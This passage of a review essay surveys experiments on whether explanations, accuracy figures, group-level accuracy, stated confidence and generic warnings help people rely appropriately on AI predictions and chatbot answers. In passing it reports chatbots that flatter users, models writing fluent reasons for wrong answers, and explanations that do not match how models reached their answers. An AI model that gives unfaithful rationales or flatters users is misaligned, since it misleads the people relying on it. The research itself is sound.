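Explanations may also have a different effect when people already know that a label is wrong, because an explanation can then only excuse the error rather than persuade them that the label is right. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) make this distinction, arguing that explanations are unlikely to raise trust if users can easily tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but may raise it if users are uncertain. If they are right, the failure of explanations to restore trust in these two experiments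 is only weak evidence against the salary result.

### Explanations when errors are harder to see

Later experiments used harder tasks. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers familiar digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. In each set, 43% of the classifications were wrong. Participants took longer with the Kannada digits and were worse at telling right classifications from wrong ones. Everyone saw look-alikes, so the experiment cannot show whether look-alikes make people without expertise more likely to excuse errors or to miss them.

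A small study of experts suggests that explanations can make a model's errors harder to notice. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to assess 36 lung nodules with a model's help, and chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw some predictions alone, some with scores for features such as the nodule's shape, and some with both scores and example images. When the model was wrong, they tended to be more confident in its prediction the more explanation they saw, and their own diagnoses were less accurate when they saw both scores and images. They had only flat images instead of the full scans they normally use, which may have made them easier to persuade. With only six participants, the study doesn't establish the effect, but the risk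 warrants further research.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and the closest to the salary task. It reports data from 2022, in which 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had influenced each score.

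Hunsicker and colleagues designed the charts to expose the errors. When a score was too low, they also shifted the bars downwards. In one chart, the final grade had a strongly negative influence even though the applicant's grade was above average. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong.

The charts did not have this effect. People who saw them were no more likely to find the wrong scores unexpected and did not report more trust in the algorithm, but their ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores than other people's did (p = 0.003). The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. The analysis was exploratory and the effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation judging by the published correlation. But it does not depend on a handful of answers, unlike the striking result for the best tweet classifier.

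## Telling users where a model fails instead of how often

The charts in the hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues drew people towards wrong scores when they should have exposed them. Designers could instead improve the error information. Someone who reads that a model is 80% accurate still doesn't know whether the prediction on the screen is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried both explaining the accuracy figure better and giving a separate one for similar cases.

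### Explaining an accuracy figure with an analogy

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications. Participants made a decision after seeing twelve facts about each application, such as income and credit history, then saw a system's advice and decided again. Of these participants, 87 saw only the advice, and another 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read both the accuracy figure and an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid or the punctuality of French trains.

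The advice was right in seven of the ten cases. In a pilot, 20 people working without it got 43% right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants in the main study could have scored 70% by always following the advice, but they averaged 52%.

Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies detectably changed how often people followed the advice. People who saw an analogy were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw the accuracy figure but no analogy and 54% for those who saw only the advice (p = 0.003 across the three groups).

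The analogies seemed to help people feel they understood the system. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding at 3.3 or 3.4 out of 5, while those who knew little about it gave about 2.9 or 3.0. He and colleagues did not test whether people had understood the figure. In a follow-up study, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.1 against 1.7 out of 6), but they agreed with the system about equally often whichever analogy they saw (p = 0.91). Because everyone in this study saw analogies, it can't confirm that analogies make people less accurate.

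He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own skill. This is plausible, because people have reason to follow a system that is 75% accurate only if they expect to do worse alone. Similarly, the speed-dating participants in Yin and colleagues' study tended to trust the model more after learning that it had outperformed them. But He and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing, so this explanation is untested.

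Participants who understood the accuracy figure perfectly would still have made some mistakes. About half of participants' errors came from following wrong advice, and they saw the same "75% accurate" beside both right and wrong advice.

### Accuracy for similar people

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave users a figure that changed from case to case. The task was to predict from 2018 census survey data whether a Californian earned more than $80,000. The model was 80% accurate on records outside its training data.

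To find the model's weak regions, Behzad and colleagues marked each training record as correctly or incorrectly classified by the model, then trained a decision tree to predict these marks. A decision tree sorts cases into final groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. This tree had 517 nodes, which implies 259 final groups. For each group, the researchers calculated the share of people the model had classified correctly.

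The researchers considered showing users the path through the tree but decided it would be too much information. Instead, they showed the overall accuracy of 80% and the "AI accuracy for similar individuals", such as 82.5%. The paper describes this as conveying the AI's awareness of its strengths and weaknesses, but users never learned which features made a person hard to classify.

The tree was only 66% accurate at telling the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, and Behzad and colleagues could not improve on this. They had trained it on equal numbers of each, so guessing would have scored about 50% on data with the same balance. Some of the model's errors probably follow no pattern, because two people with the same age, job and education can earn very different amounts.

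#### Who followed which predictions

The experiment split 272 participants into five groups of about 55. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people and learned after each one whether they were right. The model was wrong about eight of the 40. For four of these errors, the model's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which gave users a warning. For the other four, both figures were above 80% and therefore misleading.

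The table shows the four groups that had the model's help. The last three columns are approximate shares implied by the published coefficients, for someone of average age and practice score:

| What participants saw | Final accuracy | Followed right predictions | Followed errors with low figures | Followed errors with high figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 63% | 84% |
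| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the model's overall accuracy seemed to follow it slightly more whether it was right or wrong, although the increase is statistically clear only for right predictions. People who were also shown the model's accuracy for similar people were more selective. They followed right predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction, and they followed wrong ones less often when the accuracy for similar people was low, but more often when it was high.

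The evidence for better decisions is weaker. Behzad and colleagues compared each group with a separately recruited group that had no AI help and scored 78.0%. Participants who saw confidence scores or the model's accuracy for similar people did significantly better. But the benefit of showing accuracy for similar people should be judged against participants who saw only the overall accuracy. Those two groups differed by 1.9 points, less than one case in 40, and a rough test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.3.

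Behzad and colleagues also suggest that the model's accuracy for similar people helped users judge predictions slightly better than confidence scores did, but the differences were not significant. The comparison was uninformative because in every case they chose, either both figures were above 80% or neither was. Accuracy for similar people would be most useful when it contradicts the model's confidence, and the experiment left those cases out.

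#### Trust

Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the AI to give useful suggestions. Behzad and colleagues report no significant differences, but their analysis was poorly suited to finding any. It allowed the effect of each kind of information to vary with how many cases a participant got right, so the published coefficients for the groups apply to someone who got every case wrong. For someone who got 80% right, the same analysis implies that trust was 14 points higher with the overall accuracy than with the prediction alone, 12 points higher with a confidence score, and 18 points higher with accuracy for similar people.

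Such differences have a standard error of about 5 points with groups of this size, so trust probably rose. It seems to have risen about as much when people saw only the model's overall accuracy, which did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### A worked example

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle propose extending their experiment in a similar way, by grouping similar cases and showing the model's recall for each group instead of for each class. Class-level figures are a coarse version of this. When participants in the salary experiment were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw class-level figures switched to "less than $100,000" 89% of the time but to "more than $100,000" only 41% of the time. Accuracy within a group would be easier to use than recall, because it is the share of the model's predictions that are right.

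Suppose a model makes 400 yes-or-no predictions and is 80% accurate. It does very well on three quarters of the cases and badly on the rest:

| Group | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 300 | 285 | 15 | 95% |
| Hard for the model | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| All | 400 | 320 | 80 | 80% |

A user who knows only the model's overall accuracy has the same reason to doubt every prediction, which is too much doubt for the easy cases and far too little for the hard ones. Following the model every time gives 320 right answers. If the user also sees the accuracy for each group and can get 60% of the hard cases right alone, following the model only on the easy cases and answering the hard ones alone gives 345 right answers, or 86%.

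Confidence scores might not reveal the problem, because a model can be calibrated overall even when its accuracy differs between groups or predicted classes. The model could give all 400 predictions 80% confidence and still be perfectly calibrated.

Group accuracy can also restore trust more selectively than a feature chart, which can look equally convincing in the easy and hard groups. A user who doubts a prediction because of the overall error rate has good reason to trust it if it falls in the easy group, where accuracy is 95%, and even more reason to doubt it if it falls in the hard group, where accuracy is 35%. But group accuracy is still an average, so users can't tell from it which 35 of the 100 hard cases the model got right.

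The example is extreme. With only two possible answers, a developer who knew the model was right 35% of the time in one group could reverse its answers there and be right 65% of the time. Users are more likely to need a warning about a group where accuracy is 55% or 60%, or about a task with many possible answers. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) point out in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that developers often can't simply fix such weaknesses, because new training data can be expensive and correcting one kind of error may introduce others.

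### Small groups and chance

A model's accuracy on a small group of cases is uncertain. If a model gets 7 of 20 test cases right, its measured accuracy is 35%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%. That range is too wide to show whether the model does better or worse than a coin toss. With 35 right out of 100, the interval narrows to between 26% and 45%.

Searching through many groups for weak ones makes the problem worse. If a model is 80% accurate on every kind of case and a developer tests it on 259 groups of 20 cases each, about eight groups will score 60% or lower by chance. Users would then get warnings about weaknesses that don't exist. Behzad and colleagues had nearly 200,000 records, an average of hundreds per group, but a small lender or a single hospital may have far fewer. Developers can guard against false warnings by using new data to retest the weak groups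 they find.

### Choosing the groups

Developers also have to decide which cases count as similar. For a 30-year-old salesman, the model might be 90% accurate on people in his age group and 60% accurate on people in his occupation. Both figures can be correct, but a user can't tell from them how much to trust the prediction about him.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) proposes two measures for deciding which groups to warn users about. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong predictions in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the example above, the hard group has a coverage of 81% (65 of 80 errors) and an error ratio of 1.9 (65 to 35). A very broad group can have high coverage but also include many right predictions, while a narrow group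 may have a high error ratio but low coverage.

Real models' errors are often more scattered. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5. After excluding an outlier, they found only one such skill for GPT-4o, an older language model, and that skill accounted for 11% of the errors. A warning about it would be accurate but would rarely apply.

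Software can search for groups of cases where a model does poorly, with mixed results. The method in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) finds groups where people and a model differ in accuracy and describes them in words. According to Stringham and colleagues, teaching people these descriptions made them more accurate when an image-recognition model helped them, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Poor detection may be part of the reason, since in their own tests the same method did not reliably find weaknesses they already knew about.

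### Knowing what to do with a warning

Papantonis and Belle warn that figures for separate groups require some skill with numbers, and they suggest pictures or words as alternatives. Users also need to know what to do when a figure is low. Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of cases in one weak group and 20% in another. Some participants worked without the AI, some saw its predictions, and some also saw a warning whenever a case belonged to a weak group.

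For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the warning gave the AI's accuracy as 20%. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. But the warnings did not detectably improve participants' accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

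The warnings worked better when people had to tell apart two similar species of woodpecker. People could often do this on their own, but they did worse when they saw the AI's mistaken predictions, and better again when they also saw a warning. They had knowledge to fall back on, which most people lack when they try to spot a fake review.

Warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with predictions alone in any of the three tasks, and trust ratings did not differ detectably. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Participants who had the AI's help also read that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw. That inflated figure could have weakened the effect of the warnings.

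## Answers from language models: stated confidence, written reasons and general warnings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT rarely show a confidence score, a feature chart or an error rate. Their users get rough equivalents in words: a phrase such as "I am sure", a paragraph of reasons, and a notice at the bottom of the screen that AI can make mistakes. The phrase and the reasons can change from answer to answer, but the notice stays the same.

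### Internal confidence and users' estimates

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can calculate its confidence in an answer, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from that text. Each of 301 participants read 40 answers with the model's written explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

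The study used two measures. One was expected calibration error. The other, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, users' estimates | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, users |
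|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 14.1 points | 16.5 points |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than users did. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment, so even someone who knew its usual accuracy would have expected too much. The choice of questions can't explain why users overestimated PaLM2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions.

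Showing users the model's overall error rate could have corrected some of this overestimation. If a user learned that the model is right on 55% of such questions and lowered every estimate by 20 points, the estimates would be better calibrated. But their order would stay the same, so the AUC would not change and the user would be no better at telling which answers to doubt.

### Longer explanations

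In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty, in about nine words.

People had more confidence in answers that expressed more certainty. They also had more confidence in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and more again in answers with a long one. The data were 25 times as likely with a real difference between long and short explanations as without one. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase about certainty, and the data were about four times as likely without a real difference as with one.

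These AUC values are low partly because the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the two already matched, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer with low internal confidence. Users' AUC then rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration improved for all three models. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.69 with the best cut-offs but averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried.

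Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Matching the stated certainty to the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They may have had good reason to doubt the model, but they did not know enough to give better answers.

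All three models are now old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that newer models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. Stated certainty would therefore mislead users somewhat even if it accurately reflected a model's confidence.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people adopted an answer, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed about it. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four, but they never learned how accurate it was. Each answer came with a paragraph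 of reasons, links to sources, both or neither.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. Many participants would have given the same wrong answer without Theta, so the useful comparisons are between rows.

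Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and about 7 points when it was wrong. A rough test on the published figures gives a p-value below 0.01 for the increase when Theta was wrong, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Participants' ratings show why explanations did so little to help them agree more selectively. On a seven-point scale of how well the explanation justified the answer, explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

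By contrast, sources shown without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Those who did click gave more accurate answers, but they chose to click, so they may have been more careful in other ways. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that chatbots provide.

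Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. If the shares in the table held for other models, users would give more right answers with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. But they would also adopt more of the model's mistakes. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would favour explanations and might not notice these additional mistakes.

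Some of the explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. In one case, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions could account for some of the difference. The 70% figure is also striking because the evidence against the answer was on the screen and checking it took only simple arithmetic.

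*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a later study that used the same assistant, found a similar pattern. Participants answered correctly 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong, and they were more confident when it was wrong. Contradictory explanations changed their confidence but had no reliable effect on their average accuracy across right and wrong answers.

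People with medical training can also be misled by AI explanations. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Teng and colleagues found that correct AI explanations did not improve students' diagnoses, while plausible but misleading ones made their diagnoses less accurate than a control group's.

### How a written rationale differs from a feature chart

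SHAP values add up to the model's output, so a SHAP chart has to reflect what the model computed, but a written rationale has no such constraint. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as support for the answer, without assuming that it describes how the model reached it.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph for each. At most one of the two paragraphs could describe how ChatGPT would have answered the question on its own.

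Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write opposing explanations for the same answer. The model had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. The researchers then held this answer fixed and instructed the model to explain why it was sure. It wrote that the carts would move at the same speed and in the same direction. When instructed to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might move in different directions.

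Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer can depend on that text, but the text may still leave out what mattered most. Kim and colleagues cite several studies which found that language models' explanations often don't match how the models reached their answers. Users may not realise this. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answer.

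Papantonis and Belle suggest that people regain trust by inspecting a model's reasoning. Readers of a SHAP chart learn at least something about the model, but a sensible paragraph from a chatbot may tell them nothing about why it gave that answer. They may then trust the answer for a reason unrelated to the chatbot's reliability.

A written rationale has an advantage over a chart because it can contain facts about the world. People could use Theta's population figures to test its answer about Brazil, whether or not the model had used them. A bar for marital status doesn't let people test a salary prediction in this way. A written rationale can therefore be useful for checking the answer, if people do check it, even when it is poor evidence about the model.

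### What a general warning adds

Suppose two chatbots typically express 90% confidence in their answers, but one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 40%. A user who knows these error rates can work out that the second is overconfident by 30 points on average and lower their trust in its typical answer to about 60%. If both chatbots instead carry the notice "AI can make mistakes", the user can't tell them apart. The notice is also consistent with the stated 90% confidence, which already implies a 10% chance of error.

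A company would struggle to replace a general warning with a single accuracy figure, because a chatbot's accuracy depends on what people ask. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia differed by 22 percentage points between the two question sets that Steyvers and colleagues used. But most users learn little from a warning without a number. Respondents to a survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) were largely aware that such systems make errors. They disliked vague warnings about errors and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy".

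A warning might still help by prompting people to think again. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard law-school admission questions and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a disclaimer, saw it with uncertain words highlighted, or received guidance instead of a direct answer.

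These changes reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people rely less on good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people judge when to follow the advice, and only on the law-school questions. Perhaps people who doubted the advice there could reread the argument and find the flaw, whereas a photograph of a jar gave them little to check. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, although it was the only change that gave information about the model's uncertainty in a particular answer. There were only two questions of each kind, so these results may not hold for other questions.

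More detailed warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 384 people a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health information, with examples of inappropriate answers, and showed another 116 only the usual notice. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations between a user and a chatbot. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who didn't (p < 0.001). Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about risks in general.

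The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model. People rated their confidence at 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.227). Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so the experiment can't show whether the lower trust was deserved. It also can't show what the usual notice does, because every group saw some kind of notice.

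Lower trust does not always mean less influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) examined chatbots that tend to agree with and flatter users. As the title indicates, warnings changed people's opinions of these chatbots but not how much the chatbots' advice swayed them. Random highlights had a similar effect in the tweet experiment.

Even long training may not be enough to protect users from a model's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it did not measure how much the course helped.

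### Warnings and reasons together

No known experiment has given users a statement of confidence in a particular answer, written reasons for that answer, and either an accuracy figure or a general warning. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and uncertainty highlighting in separate groups. Steyvers and colleagues combined stated certainty with reasons but gave no warning or error rate.

The closest test of a warning beside written reasons is *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the screen showed feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, with arguments for the other. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Kıyak and colleagues reported that the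 warning did not change how students responded to the advice.

Because every student saw reasons, the trial can't show whether the reasons overcame the warning in the way that Papantonis and Belle think explanations overcome a poor error rate. The warning might have failed without the reasons too. Testing this would have required two more groups that saw only the opposing diagnosis, one with the warning and one without. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so a student who switched to the other diagnosis had not necessarily made a mistake.
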